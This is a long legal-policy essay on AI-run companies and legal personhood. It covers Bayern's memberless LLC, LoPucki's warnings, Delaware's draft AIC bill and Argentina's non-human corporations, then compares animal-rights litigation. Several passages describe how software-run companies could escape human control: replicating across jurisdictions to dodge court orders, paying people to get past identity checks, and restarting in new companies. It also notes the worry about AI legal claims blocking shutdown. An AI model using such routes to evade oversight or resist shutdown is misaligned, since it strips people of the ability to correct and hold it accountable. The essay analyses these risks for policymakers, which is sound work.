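The legal scholar Shawn Bayern (2014) proposed the method in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*. Bitcoin had made it easier for software to do business without the traditional financial system, and Bayern wanted a legal form to match. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Human Indignity*, reproduces the steps:

1. A person forms an LLC and is its only member.
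2. The person enters into an operating agreement that governs what the company does.
3. The agreement commits the company to act as the software determines.
4. The person withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

Bayern gives the example of a program that runs a Bitcoin vending machine business. If a supplier took payment and delivered nothing, the program could have the company sue. The program wouldn't need to be conscious, or even clever; Yampolskiy points out that a few "if" statements would be enough.

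In *Autonomous Organizations*, Bayern uses "legal personhood" to mean only the most basic capacities in private law, such as the ability to make contracts. Even these capacities belong to the company, and the software can use them because it controls the company.

### Would statutes or courts stop it?

The last step is the weakest. Dilendorf's *Forming and operating a Wyoming DAO LLC* (2021) explains that when a Wyoming LLC loses its last member, that person or their legal representative has 90 days to name a new one. If nobody does, the company would ordinarily have to dissolve. Operating agreements can override many of the default rules in LLC law, so this step depends largely on whether a given state lets them override this rule.

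Bayern (2019) also describes versions in which the company keeps its members but takes away their power. The company could have one member who has agreed by contract not to change the operating agreement, or thousands of members who can act only if they all agree. A law against companies without members would not affect either version.

Judges might still refuse to allow it. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern rejects three reasons they might give: that the result is too far outside legal experience, that robots might take over the world, and that law exists to promote human rights. In a Cambridge University Press (2021) interview, he says that the structures "already work today", but grants that in law "everything is subject to dispute".

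His argument is stronger on what the statutes permit than on what judges would do. A judge who found the result absurd could interpret an unclear provision against it, or look for a human to hold responsible. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* mentions a federal court in California that did something similar. The court found that the law could treat a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that runs itself through software on a blockchain, as a general partnership, which removes limited liability. Someone who registers an LLC is trying to avoid that outcome, so the case is only a partial guide.

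If one state refused to allow AI-run companies, they could still be formed in another. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts generally apply the law of the place where a company was formed to its internal arrangements, so AI-run companies from a single permissive state could operate across the country. Bayern concludes that only a fundamental overhaul of business law could prevent this. That seems too strong, because a state can regulate what outside companies do within its borders, for example by requiring each one to name a human who can shut it down.

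### LoPucki's warning

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki accepts that Bayern's method works and considers it dangerous. LoPucki's article *Algorithmic Entities*, which Yampolskiy quotes at length, says that such a company would have many rights besides the ability to make contracts, and that the software could use them through the company. These include privacy, free speech, protection from unreasonable searches and perhaps the right to spend money on political campaigns.

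LoPucki gives three reasons why these companies would be more dangerous than ones that humans control:

- **Ruthlessness.** Almost any human controller would refuse to do some things, but software may have no sympathy for the people it harms.
- **Lack of deterrence.** A government can threaten a human controller with prison, and friends or colleagues can apply pressure. With no human in control, neither works.
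- **Replication.** In some places, forming a new company takes an hour and costs $70. If copies of the software ran companies in three jurisdictions, a court order against one would leave the other two untouched.

LoPucki lists reasons people might set up such companies, including philanthropy, curiosity and terrorism. The most ordinary is avoiding liability. A founder could tell the software to maximise profit, let it choose how, and later say that she had no control over what it did.

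Replication may be harder than LoPucki suggests. Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, said an AI agent probably couldn't start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the process, according to Government Technology. Banks also usually ask which humans own or control a business before opening an account. But the software could pay someone to help start the LLC and open the account, and in Bayern's method a human founds the company anyway.

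### Delaware's draft

Delaware may create a type of company for AI agents to run, though each one would always have an owner. A state committee proposed the legislation in June 2026, Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported. The draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026), calls this type of company an artificial intelligence company, or AIC, and would allow it for a 30-month trial.

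Each AIC would have exactly one member, which would own it and supply its capital. The draft's definition of a member includes individuals, but only organisations could apply to join the trial. An AI agent would manage the business. The AIC could hold property, make contracts, and "sue and be sued" in its own name. During the trial it could deal only with other organisations.

The member would not usually owe the AIC's debts if the AIC had enough capital. The member would be liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or let the AIC do business that the member should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. The member would also have to name an individual as its representative.

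An AIC would dissolve if it had no member, which rules out Bayern's final step. One AIC could not be the member of another, so an agent could not build a chain of them. Applicants would also have to swear that they could terminate the agent.

Under an unusual rule in the draft, only the AIC's member (its owner) could start a lawsuit in its name, so the agent could not sue anyone on its own. The AIC could therefore sue its owner only if the owner started the case, though the owner could sue the AIC. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* reported that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction", which doesn't match the June text.

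The owner could still face a few claims. If the owner failed to keep the AIC adequately funded, the AIC's creditors could enforce that duty. A court-appointed receiver winding up a failed AIC might also be able to recover money the owner had wrongly taken out. In both cases, humans or other companies would be trying to get their money back, much as Salomon's liquidator was.

The draft gives the agent almost no rights. The operating agreement would bind the agent, but only the AIC and its member could enforce it. The member could alter the agent's abilities and training, as long as the agreement still described them correctly. One definition is riskier because it counts an AI agent as a "person" where the word refers to the AIC's manager. The drafters probably did this so that rules about what a person knows or signs would cover the agent. But a broad definition of "person" helped Hobby Lobby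 win its case, so another word would be safer.

Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay, the chief executive of the AI company Norm Ai, defended the idea in a Fortune commentary (2026), arguing that giving an AI system a legal form creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". The value of that target depends on the minimum capital, which the draft leaves to the secretary of state. If the AIC caused more harm than its assets could cover, a victim would have to show that the owner had lost its protection from liability.

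Legislators are likely to introduce the bill in 2027. Even if it passed, the legislature could amend or repeal it at any time, and the change would affect every existing AIC.

### Milei's "non-human corporations"

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, made a more ambitious offer in the Financial Times in early June 2026. His article was headlined "Argentina invites AI to free itself", according to *Milei’s proposal to allow ‘non-human corporations’ run by AI causes concern*. He promised AI companies freedom from regulation, low taxes and a new legal category, the non-human corporation, which AI agents or robots could run. Such a company could sign contracts and hold assets, and human shareholders would be optional.

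The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) points out that the bill his government had sent to Congress on 29 May depends more on humans than the article did. The bill would replace a 1972 companies law, and its most autonomous type of company is modelled on a DAO. The owners would hold digital tokens, and the software would have to ensure that only members with verified identities could buy or transfer them. The software could run the company's operations, but the administrators would have to be natural persons. Like other companies, the company could sue and be sued through a human representative.

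The company would use its own assets to pay its debts and compensate for any harm its software caused. Administrators would be liable for deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of their powers and breaches of the law. The promoter, who founds the company, would have unlimited liability for obligations incurred in forming it, but only until it was properly registered. After that, a creditor might have no claim against any human.

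Harari replied that removing accountable humans from companies would leave nobody to punish. Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company, and Harari pointed out that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire.

In *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026), published on 18 June, Milei answered that the Dutch company could do this because the state had given it military and governing powers. He argued that legal personhood gives a company a "net worth" that its victims can claim against, so the riskier AI-run companies are, the stronger the case for it. Harari had suggested that bankruptcy would be like death for an AI, and Milei replied that, if so, AI-run companies should be more careful than human executives, who risk only prison.

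His point about assets is reasonable, as long as the law requires the company to hold enough of them. The bankruptcy argument is weaker because it assumes that the software's fate depends on the company's. A program that can start again in a new company loses little when the old one fails.

The Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* quotes Milei as defending "legal personhood to AI agents", but the text from his office refers to "an AI company". Under the bill, the company, not the AI system that runs it, is the legal person.

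The bill has moved slowly. The deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, presented it to a Senate committee in June, where it met objections about liability, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). It then stalled until the committee took it up again on 11 August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). The committee was still hearing from specialists later that month (La Prensa, 2026, *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*). A separate bill in the lower house, with "human responsibility" in its title, also covers automated companies.

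### The founder who stops paying

Suppose Ines owns a small travel agency in the United States. She forms an LLC, gives it $10,000 and signs an operating agreement that lets an AI agent make all the LLC's decisions. Her agency isn't a separate company, so she personally hires the LLC to answer her customers' messages for a year, at $2,000 a month. She then withdraws as a member of the LLC, following Bayern's method. She stops paying after four months. The LLC works for two more months without pay, then ends the service and sues her.

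If the LLC is valid, this is an ordinary claim for breach of contract. LLC law gives the company the capacity to sue, and the unpaid bills give it standing. Contract law lets it bring the claim without special permission from a legislature. The LLC can have a contract with its founder because, as in Salomon's case, the law treats them as separate persons.

Ines owes $4,000 for the two months of unpaid work. The company also lost the last six months of the contract, worth $12,000. If each month would have cost it $500 to provide, it saved $3,000, so its loss on those months is $9,000. Its total claim is therefore $13,000, less anything it could reasonably have earned by replacing her business. The agent would need to hire a lawyer, since American courts generally don't let companies represent themselves.

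Whether the case ever starts depends on who controls the company.

| Type of company | Who could decide to sue its founder? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary LLC with the founder as its only member | The founder, who can overrule the software |
| Bayern's LLC with no members | The software |
| Delaware's AIC | The member, which is the founder unless it has sold the company |
| Argentina's DAO-style company | Human administrators |

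Only Bayern's version leaves the decision to the software, and it is also the most likely to fail in court. If a judge ruled that the LLC had dissolved when Ines left, someone winding it up might still collect the $13,000, but that person would make the decision.

Suppose Ines also logs into the company's account and deletes the agent's memory. If the LLC owned those files, it could claim the cost of restoring them, as it could for a customer database. It could not claim for any harm to the agent, because the agent isn't the plaintiff and nobody owed it a duty. The company's case against Ines would continue even if the company replaced the agent with a cheaper model.

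A contract could come closer to protecting the agent. The LLC could insist on a term requiring Ines to give ninety days' notice before deleting any memory she stored for it. If she broke that term, the company could sue, though normally only for its own loss. An AI-run company could therefore negotiate something like the ninety-day rule even if no legislature had decided that AI systems deserve protection.

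### Is this part of the slope?

Ines's LLC doesn't depend on any law that protects AI systems, so repealing such a law would not stop its lawsuit. A legislator weighing a limited protection should therefore treat AI-run companies as already possible without it.

If the ninety-day rule were badly drafted and let any "person" who suffered a loss sue, an AI-run company that owned the deleted memory could sue under it. The company would still be suing over its own loss, not the AI's, and a legislature could prevent even this by leaving enforcement to a regulator.

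AI control of companies could also lead to AI rights. Yampolskiy suggests that once AI systems have used companies to obtain a kind of personhood, legislators may grant them equal rights directly. This is a slippery-slope argument against letting AI systems run companies without human control. It gives a legislator who accepts it good reason to let only humans start lawsuits in such a company's name, but no reason to vote against a notice period for deleting an assistant's memory.

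## Did laws protecting animals lead to claims against their owners?

Laws protecting animals led to many claims against owners, but prosecutors, regulators and campaigners brought nearly all of them. After two centuries of such laws, no animal in Britain or the United States has won a lawsuit against its owner. Courts in Argentina and Ecuador have recognised animals as having rights, and the Argentine courts relied partly on an ordinary cruelty law.

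Animals are a better comparison than corporations for limited protections for AI systems. Legislatures protected animals without letting them sue, whereas they gave corporations that power from the start.

### From cattle to crabs

In 1821 the Irish politician Richard Martin asked the British Parliament to punish cruelty to horses. According to E. S. Turner's history *All Heaven in a Rage* (1964), one member joked that Martin would be legislating for dogs next, and another shouted "And cats!" The bill failed, but in 1822 Parliament passed a similar one, with fines of up to £5 for cruelly beating horses, cattle or sheep. Parliament did extend the law to dogs and other domestic animals in 1835.

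Under the 1822 act anyone could complain to a magistrate, and in 1824 campaigners founded a society, later the RSPCA, to bring such cases. Owners therefore faced complaints from strangers as well as officials from the beginning. But these were criminal cases, in which the animal was not a party and received nothing.

Penalties have become much harsher since then. Courts in England and Wales can now imprison someone for up to five years for animal cruelty. In the United States, only four states treated any animal cruelty as a felony, or serious crime, before 1986, but all fifty did by 2014.

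The federal Animal Welfare Act of 1966 originally covered dogs, cats and a few other species in laboratories and the businesses that supplied them. Congress extended it to zoos and circuses in 1970. Inspectors from the Department of Agriculture enforce the act, and private parties have no right to sue owners under it. In 2000 the department settled a lawsuit by agreeing to regulate the treatment of laboratory rats, mice and birds, but Congress limited that expansion two years later by excluding those bred for research.

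In 2016, Connecticut came closer to giving animals a representative. Its law allows a judge in a cruelty case involving a dog or cat to appoint a lawyer or law student as an advocate, who can review records, attend hearings and make recommendations. Under the statute, the advocate represents "the interests of justice" rather than the animal, and can take part only in a case that someone else has brought.

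The list of protected species is still growing. *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future of Legal Personhood*, by Sebo, recounts that a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch reported in 2021 that there was a realistic possibility of sentience in octopuses, crabs and their relatives. The British government then included them in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. The act set up a committee to report on whether ministers have properly considered animals' welfare when making policy. It did not create any new offence for owners or give animals any legal claims.

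Legislators have shielded farmers from much of this growth. The Animal Welfare Act excludes animals raised for food. Oregon's neglect law generally doesn't apply to commercially grown poultry, or to animals kept according to good husbandry practices, unless the owner was grossly negligent. These exemptions are hard to justify by the animals' interests, since a pig can suffer as much as a dog. They have lasted because farming matters to the economy and farmers organise to defend them.

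### Lawsuits by humans

Humans can sometimes sue over how someone treats an animal. Marc Jurnove, a regular visitor to a zoo on Long Island, was upset to see a chimpanzee living alone there. He sued the Department of Agriculture for allowing such conditions. In 1998 a federal appeals court held that his own distress gave him standing to sue, but he lost the case two years later.

Owners face a more direct threat under the Endangered Species Act, which lets "any person" sue to stop a violation. Visitors to the Cricket Hollow Zoo in Iowa used this provision to sue the couple who owned the zoo. In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld an order that removed the couple's lemurs and tigers.

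The Iowa owners lost their animals even though no animal could sue them. A limited protection for AI systems could have the same effect if "any person" could enforce it. The friend who was fond of the deleted assistant could then sue the subscriber in her own name, if she could show that she had been injured herself.

### A horse sues its former owner

In March 2017 a neighbour persuaded Gwendolyn Vercher of Oregon to get veterinary help for her horse. The court's opinion in *Justice v. Vercher* (Animal Legal & Historical Center, 2022) describes the horse as about 300 pounds underweight, with lice, a skin infection and frostbite. Vercher gave him to a rescue group, which renamed him Justice. She pleaded guilty to first-degree animal neglect, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation and $4,000 in restitution (Oregon Family Farm Association, *Oregon Court*, 2022).

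The restitution covered only the cost of Justice's care before 6 July 2017, but he would need special care for the rest of his life. In May 2018 Kim Mosiman, who ran the rescue group, filed a civil complaint with the horse as plaintiff and herself as his guardian. It claimed the cost of his later care, compensation for his pain and suffering, and legal fees. According to The Chronicle's *Can a horse sue for damages*, his lawyers wanted at least $100,000. Mosiman had already set up a trust for Justice's care, which could have held any money he won.

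Mosiman relied on negligence per se, a doctrine that lets a plaintiff use someone's breach of a safety law as proof of negligence. The plaintiff must belong to the group that legislators meant to protect and must have suffered the kind of injury they meant to prevent. A starved horse fits both requirements well. The case is the closest existing test of the slippery-slope objection because Mosiman tried to turn a limited protection that the state enforced into an animal's own claim against its former owner.

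She could also point to earlier steps in the same direction. Oregon judges had already decided that:

- each neglected animal counts as a separate "victim" when a court works out how many convictions an owner should receive;
- police may enter private land without a warrant to rescue an animal in urgent need;
- an owner's right to privacy doesn't prevent a blood test on a dog that police have lawfully seized.

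Mosiman argued that the cruelty laws gave animals "a limited form of legal personhood". The trial judge disagreed, warned of the "profound implications" of letting an animal sue, and awarded Vercher $1,500 in legal fees, according to ABA Journal.

In August 2022 the Oregon Court of Appeals unanimously upheld the dismissal. Presiding Judge Darleen Ortega wrote that only humans and the legal entities they create can sue under Oregon's common law, the law that judges develop through their decisions. The neglect statute restricts what owners may do with an unusual kind of property, but gives the property no rights. The earlier rulings did not help Mosiman because the judges had limited them to narrow questions. In the "victim" case, for example, they had said they were not deciding whether animals deserved to be treated as victims.

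Ortega also doubted that Mosiman could act for the horse. Some countries have guardians for rivers, but Oregon had no procedure for appointing a guardian for an animal. A neglected horse presumably wants food and care, Ortega wrote, but that doesn't mean it wants to sue its former owner for damages. She left open the possibility that the legislature could let a person sue on an animal's behalf for specified damages. Oregon's Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2023.

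Farmers had also made a slippery-slope argument. East Oregonian's *Animals lack the right to file lawsuits, Oregon Court of Appeals says* (2022) reported that three farm groups feared a precedent that would let activists sue meat and dairy producers. Mary Anne Cooper of the Oregon Farm Bureau said the activists' ultimate goal was "to stop the ownership of animals". Mosiman answered that her legal claim would apply only to animals already entitled to minimum care. The farming exemptions would also have blocked many suits, because a claim like hers requires a breach of the neglect law.

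The case shows that judges can extend a protection several times and still refuse to let the protected animal sue. Each of the earlier rulings had strengthened the state's position against an owner, whereas Mosiman was asking for a claim that belonged to the horse.

### Whales and a monkey

In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a lawyer sued in the name of all the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises to challenge the US Navy's use of powerful sonar. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that the Constitution allows Congress to let animals sue, just as it allows suits by companies and infants. But Congress had not done so. The Endangered Species Act lets "any person" sue, and its definition of a person does not include animals.

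The whales' lawyer had relied on a remark from 1988, when the same court wrote that an endangered Hawaiian bird had "legal status". The judges dismissed the remark as nonbinding rhetoric, according to a footnote in Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025). In the *Santa Clara* railroad case, an equally casual remark about corporations had become accepted law within three years. A casual remark in a judgment can therefore start a slippery slope, but only if later judges choose to rely on it.

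The Ninth Circuit took the same approach in *Naruto v. Slater* (2018). Naruto, a macaque in Indonesia, had taken pictures of himself with the photographer David Slater's camera, and the campaign group PETA sued Slater in the monkey's name for copyright infringement. The judges accepted that Naruto had constitutional standing, because the whale case bound them, but held that the Copyright Act doesn't let animals sue. They also doubted that PETA could represent Naruto, since it had no closer relationship with him than with any other animal. One judge worried that campaigners would use animals as pawns for their causes.

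Slater didn't own Naruto, so this was not a claim against an owner. But it shows that a failed claim can still cost the defendant money. In a 2017 settlement with PETA, reached before the appeal court ruled, Slater agreed to give a quarter of his future income from the pictures to charities that protect macaques.

### Happy the elephant

Since 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, has tried to free animals through habeas corpus, a legal procedure that makes whoever is holding a prisoner justify the detention. Its best-known case concerned Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo since 1977. She had passed a test of whether an animal recognises itself in a mirror, and experts said elephants can plan, grieve and understand others' emotions. The group wanted a court to send Happy to a sanctuary but did not accuse the zoo of breaking any animal welfare law.

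New York's highest court ruled 5–2 against the Nonhuman Rights Project. In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, Chief Judge Janet DiFiore (2022) wrote for the majority that habeas corpus protects humans because they are human, and that another animal's intelligence makes no difference. She added that animals can't bear legal duties, and that moving an animal from one enclosure to another isn't the release that habeas corpus provides.

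The group said it was asking for only one right for one elephant. DiFiore replied that granting it "would have an enormous destabilizing impact on modern society". She thought the ruling's logic would call into question pet ownership and the use of service animals, and could disrupt farming and medical research. Farmers, pet owners, police forces and researchers would have to defend themselves against an "inevitable flood of petitions", she argued, and judges would have no clear way to decide which species qualified, who could speak for them or when confinement was unjust. She asked whether dogs, pigs and chickens would qualify if elephants did and ants didn't.

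DiFiore combines the logical and causal forms of the slippery-slope argument. Her question about pigs and chickens is harder to answer than her causal claim. The causal claim is weaker because she doesn't estimate how many people would file petitions or give any reason to think that later judges would grant them.

Judge Rowan Wilson, who dissented, called some of the predicted consequences "facially preposterous". He would have given Happy a hearing, at which a judge would weigh the value of keeping her at the zoo against the value of moving her. By his reasoning, the same evidence would get an ant a hearing too, but no one could produce it for an ant. Claims on behalf of dogs would fail because domestication has suited dogs to living with people.

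Wilson also argued that courts are good at stopping principles from reaching their logical conclusions. A year earlier, the same court had let a grandmother seek compensation for the distress of seeing her granddaughter killed, without allowing such claims from everyone who witnesses an accident. His main historical example is a 1772 case in which an English judge used habeas corpus to free James Sommersett, an enslaved man. Thousands of people were enslaved in England at the time, but no rush of petitions followed. Wilson stressed that he wasn't equating enslaved people with elephants.

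Neither example is as reassuring to an owner as Wilson suggests. In the grandmother's case, the court widened a category that had covered only closer relatives. Wilson also praises the slavery cases for provoking public debate and sometimes leading to wider legal change. That change was right, but it still shows how one ruling can make later ones more likely. Sebo goes further than Wilson and argues for going down the slope.

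Judge Jenny Rivera, the other dissenter, would have ordered Happy's move immediately. She thought the right to liberty came from autonomy, the ability to direct one's own behaviour, which some animals have. She considered it circular for the majority to say that humans have this right because they are human. She too set apart dogs, cats, horses and chickens, which people have bred for thousands of years to live alongside humans. DiFiore replied that farmers routinely keep cows, pigs and chickens in far tighter confinement than Happy's. This is DiFiore's best point, because being bred for human use doesn't show that an animal is comfortable.

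Rivera also wrote that legislators could not limit an autonomous animal's right to liberty. Even the court's majority agreed that New York's legislature can't restrict habeas corpus. If Happy had won, legislators could not have reversed the result by a simple majority vote, the way they can repeal a statute. People who worry about slippery slopes therefore have more reason to fear a right that judges create this way than a protection that legislators pass.

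New York's existing protections for animals helped the zoo's case. DiFiore listed laws that prohibit torturing and abandoning animals, allow trusts for pets, and let judges consider a pet's best interests in a divorce. She concluded that legislators had protected animals while still distinguishing them from persons. Wilson drew the opposite conclusion from the same laws, citing Hohfeld's principle that every duty has a matching right. He inferred that a ban on torturing dogs gives dogs a right not to be tortured. Two months later, Ortega's court rejected a similar argument about Oregon's neglect law.

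### Chimpanzees, more elephants and the word "person"

Courts in other states have reached the same result as New York, usually with less emphasis on the consequences. In January 2025 all six participating justices of Colorado's Supreme Court rejected a habeas corpus petition on behalf of five elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. The state's habeas statute applies to "any person", which the court held means a human being. The justices mentioned DiFiore's concerns but gave more weight to the legislature's silence. They quoted the whale case's statement that legislators who wanted to let animals sue "could, and should, have said so plainly".

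The group had lost every such petition by then, but it could still cause owners a lot of trouble. The case lasted 19 months, and Cheyenne Mountain Zoo (2025) called it frivolous.

The Michigan case concerned seven chimpanzees at a family-owned zoo. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*, Ackerman (2025) wrote the appeal court's decision that chimpanzees are not persons for this purpose. The judges made a version of the slippery-slope argument, saying that an exception for intelligent animals "has no natural stopping point" (CBS News, *Chimpanzees don't have human rights, must stay in Michigan zoo, court rules*).

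In July 2026, the Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026). Justice Elizabeth Welch dissented, objecting to the lower court's argument that chimpanzees can't be persons because they can't agree to obey society's laws. By that reasoning, she wrote, people too young or too ill to make decisions would not be persons either. The Nonhuman Rights Project asked the court to reconsider in August, in its *Motion for Reconsideration* (2026).

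A Pennsylvania court rejected a habeas corpus petition for five elephants at the Pittsburgh Zoo in an opinion of only a few pages. "Chattels have no right to the Great Writ," wrote Kunselman (2026) in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, meaning that movable property has no right to habeas corpus. Pennsylvania's general definition of "person" lists companies, trusts and natural persons, among others. A similar federal definition helped Hobby Lobby win its case because it mentions corporations, but Pennsylvania's definition did not help the elephants.

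Hawaii may be the next state to decide whether captive animals have a right to freedom. In June 2026, its Supreme Court agreed to consider the case of Mari and Vaigai, two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo (McKay, 2026, *Hawaii's Highest Court Agrees To Hear Elephants' Bid for Freedom*). *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Is Worthy Of Freedom From Captivity* (Angarone, 2026) covers the November hearing. The campaigners told the judges that the elephants have a right to "liberty" and should move to a sanctuary (blooloop, 2026, *Honolulu Zoo elephants seek legal right to "liberty" in Hawaii Supreme Court*). A win would be the first of its kind in the United States.

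Some legislatures haven't waited for the courts. Idaho and Utah, for example, have passed laws that deny personhood to animals and AI systems together.

### Where courts have ruled for an animal

Argentina offers the best evidence for the slippery-slope objection. Since 1954 a criminal law there has punished anyone who mistreats animals or makes them a "victim" of cruelty. The jurist Eugenio Zaffaroni argued that this law protects a right belonging to the animal itself. In a December 2014 case about Sandra, an orangutan at the Buenos Aires zoo, a federal criminal court cited Zaffaroni and wrote that animals are subjects of rights. The next year a city judge, Elena Liberatori, relied partly on the 1954 law to recognise Sandra as a subject of rights, and ordered the city to give her suitable conditions. Sandra moved to a sanctuary in Florida in 2019.

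In 2016 a judge in Mendoza, another Argentine city, granted habeas corpus to a chimpanzee for the first time. Cecilia had lived alone in the local zoo since her companions died. The judge, María Alejandra Mauricio, declared Cecilia a non-human subject of rights and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil, where she arrived in 2017. Mauricio added that she was not giving animals the rights that humans have.

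The legislators who voted for the cruelty law in 1954 probably did not expect it to lead to these orders. But the orders came sixty years later and affected public zoos, not pet owners or farmers. Lawyers have since brought claims for other captive animals in Argentina, with mixed results. The country still farms more than 50 million cattle.

An owner brought the case in Ecuador to get her pet back. Ana Burbano, a librarian, had illegally kept a woolly monkey called Estrellita at home for 18 years. Officials seized the monkey in 2019 and put her in a zoo, where she died within weeks. Burbano didn't know Estrellita had died when she asked a court to return her through habeas corpus.

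In January 2022 Ecuador's Constitutional Court ruled that wild animals have rights under the constitution, which has recognised rights of nature since 2008. It found that both the officials and Burbano had violated Estrellita's rights, Burbano by keeping her as a pet. The court told the legislature to consider a law on animal rights but accepted that people may eat animals. Ecuador started with a constitutional right, which is much broader than a ban on cruelty.

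Courts can also undo such rulings. Colombia's Supreme Court granted habeas corpus to a spectacled bear called Chucho in July 2017, but another of its chambers reversed the decision within weeks. The country's Constitutional Court confirmed in 2020 that habeas corpus wasn't available to animals.

### Did the early protections cause the later claims?

Many of these claims didn't depend on a law protecting animals.

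| Animal | Who had to answer the claim | Did the claim depend on a law protecting animals? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whales, dolphins and porpoises (2004) | US president and defense secretary | Yes | Dismissed |
| Naruto, a macaque (2018) | Photographer | No | Dismissed |
| Justice, a horse (2022) | Former owner | Yes | Dismissed |
| Happy, an elephant (2022) | Zoo | No | Dismissed |
| Sandra, an orangutan (2014–15) | City and its zoo | Partly | Better conditions |
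| Estrellita, a woolly monkey (2022) | Officials | Mainly on constitutional rights of nature | Court found violations after her death |

The habeas corpus petitions rest on evidence about animals' minds, so campaigners could have filed Happy's even if New York had never banned cruelty. Only the claims for Justice, the whales and Sandra were clearly attempts to build on a protective law, and only Sandra's succeeded. Three cases are too few to estimate a probability, especially since lawyers choose which cases to bring.

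Protective laws may still have had an indirect effect by changing attitudes. Several generations of people have grown up with laws that treat animal suffering as important, and some of those people became judges. But scientific research on animals probably changed attitudes as well, and the dissents in New York and Michigan discuss that research at length. There is no good way to separate the effect of the laws from the effect of the research.

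Attempts to sue have multiplied. The Nonhuman Rights Project began with chimpanzees in New York and has since filed petitions for chimpanzees or elephants in at least six other states. It filed against the Colorado zoo even though it had lost all of its earlier cases. Owners therefore have some reason to worry about being sued, but little reason to expect to lose.

People underestimated how much protection itself would grow. The law extended from horses to dogs within 14 years and to octopuses within 200, and the maximum penalty rose from a small fine to five years in prison. Someone who opposed the 1822 act because it would lead to stricter rules for owners would have been right, but the fear that horses would end up suing has not come true in Britain.

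### Where the comparison with AI fails

Animals depend on humans to bring their cases, which has limited the number of claims. A campaign group with a small legal team can bring cases against only a few zoos at a time. An AI system can draft a complaint in minutes, and copies of it could draft thousands, each in the name of a different assistant. Even if a court dismissed them all, the owners would still have to respond. The flood of petitions DiFiore warned of was speculative for elephants but would be a more serious problem for AI. Courts could reduce the problem by requiring a human lawyer to sign each complaint.

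An AI system can also state its wishes fluently, although its developer's training might have produced them. Ortega's doubts about guardians depended on a horse's inability to express its wishes in a form that a court would recognise. Being able to communicate may not be enough, however. Welch's dissent describes Bruno, a chimpanzee in a biomedical laboratory who had learned some sign language. When a researcher asked for his name, Bruno signed "key out". Welch was the only justice to write in favour of hearing the Michigan appeal.

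Courts have also said that animals can't hold rights because they can't accept legal duties. An AI system can follow written rules, so its lawyers could argue that it meets this test. They would have more trouble with DiFiore's main reason. She wrote that habeas corpus belongs to humans because they are human, which excludes an AI system no matter what it can do.

In other ways an AI system would have a weaker case than the animals that lost. Nobody in Happy's case disputed that elephants have feelings, and Oregon's legislature has formally recognised that animals can feel pain, stress and fear. There is no such agreement about AI. Even the New York dissenters might have rejected an AI assistant's claim, because they distinguished wild animals from those that humans had bred to live alongside them. Assistants are closer to the second group, since developers design them to work for people.

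## How harmful would claims by AI systems be?

In the earlier example, a legislator had reason to reject a notice period only if she expected the harm from lawsuits by AI systems to be more than about 56 times the good done by the notice period. If she expected the lawsuits to do more good than harm, the chance that a notice period would lead to them would be a reason to adopt it.

Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, argues for accepting the slope from limited protections to legal claims because some future AI systems may deserve such claims. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that humans would be safer if advanced AI systems could sue. Critics worry most about a different kind of claim, one that stops humans from switching off a dangerous system.

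### One chance in twenty

Sebo thinks most people would agree that a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing serious harm deserves at least some weight. He therefore argues that the law should give a being some protection if there is at least that much chance that it is entitled to legal protection for its own sake.

To estimate the chance for AI systems, Sebo considers four views about what makes something a legal person: membership of the human species, a social contract, membership of a community, or certain capacities. Each of the last three has a demanding version and a less demanding one. For example, the demanding version of the capacities view requires the ability to assess one's own beliefs and desires rationally, while the less demanding version requires only the ability to feel pleasure or pain, or to pursue goals. Sebo thinks the demanding versions are implausible because they exclude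 many humans, including infants, but he keeps them in the calculation.

He then chooses probabilities that he considers too sceptical:

| View of personhood | Probability that it is right | Probability that it covers AI systems, if right | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species membership | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Demanding versions of the other three | 1/8 each, 3/8 in total | 0 | 0 |
| Less demanding versions of the other three | 1/8 each, 3/8 in total | 1/8 | 3/64 |

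The result, 3/64, is about 0.047, which is 47 times the one-in-a-thousand threshold, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. To get below the threshold, someone who accepted the second column would have to put the chance that the less demanding views cover AI systems below about 1 in 375. That much confidence would be hard to justify for future systems, which are the ones Sebo has in mind.

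The calculation is less successful at showing that AI systems should be able to sue, because it estimates the chance that they are persons, not which claims they would have. Sebo gets from a small chance of personhood to actual personhood by assuming that the law must classify everything as a person or a nonperson, and that only persons can be protected for their own sake. He acknowledges that his argument depends on this, and that an intermediate category such as "quasi-person" might work instead. Under Kurki's bundle theory, the law does not have to choose between person and nonperson. A one-in-twenty chance could be a good reason to require notice before deletion but a poor reason to let a guardian sue over it.

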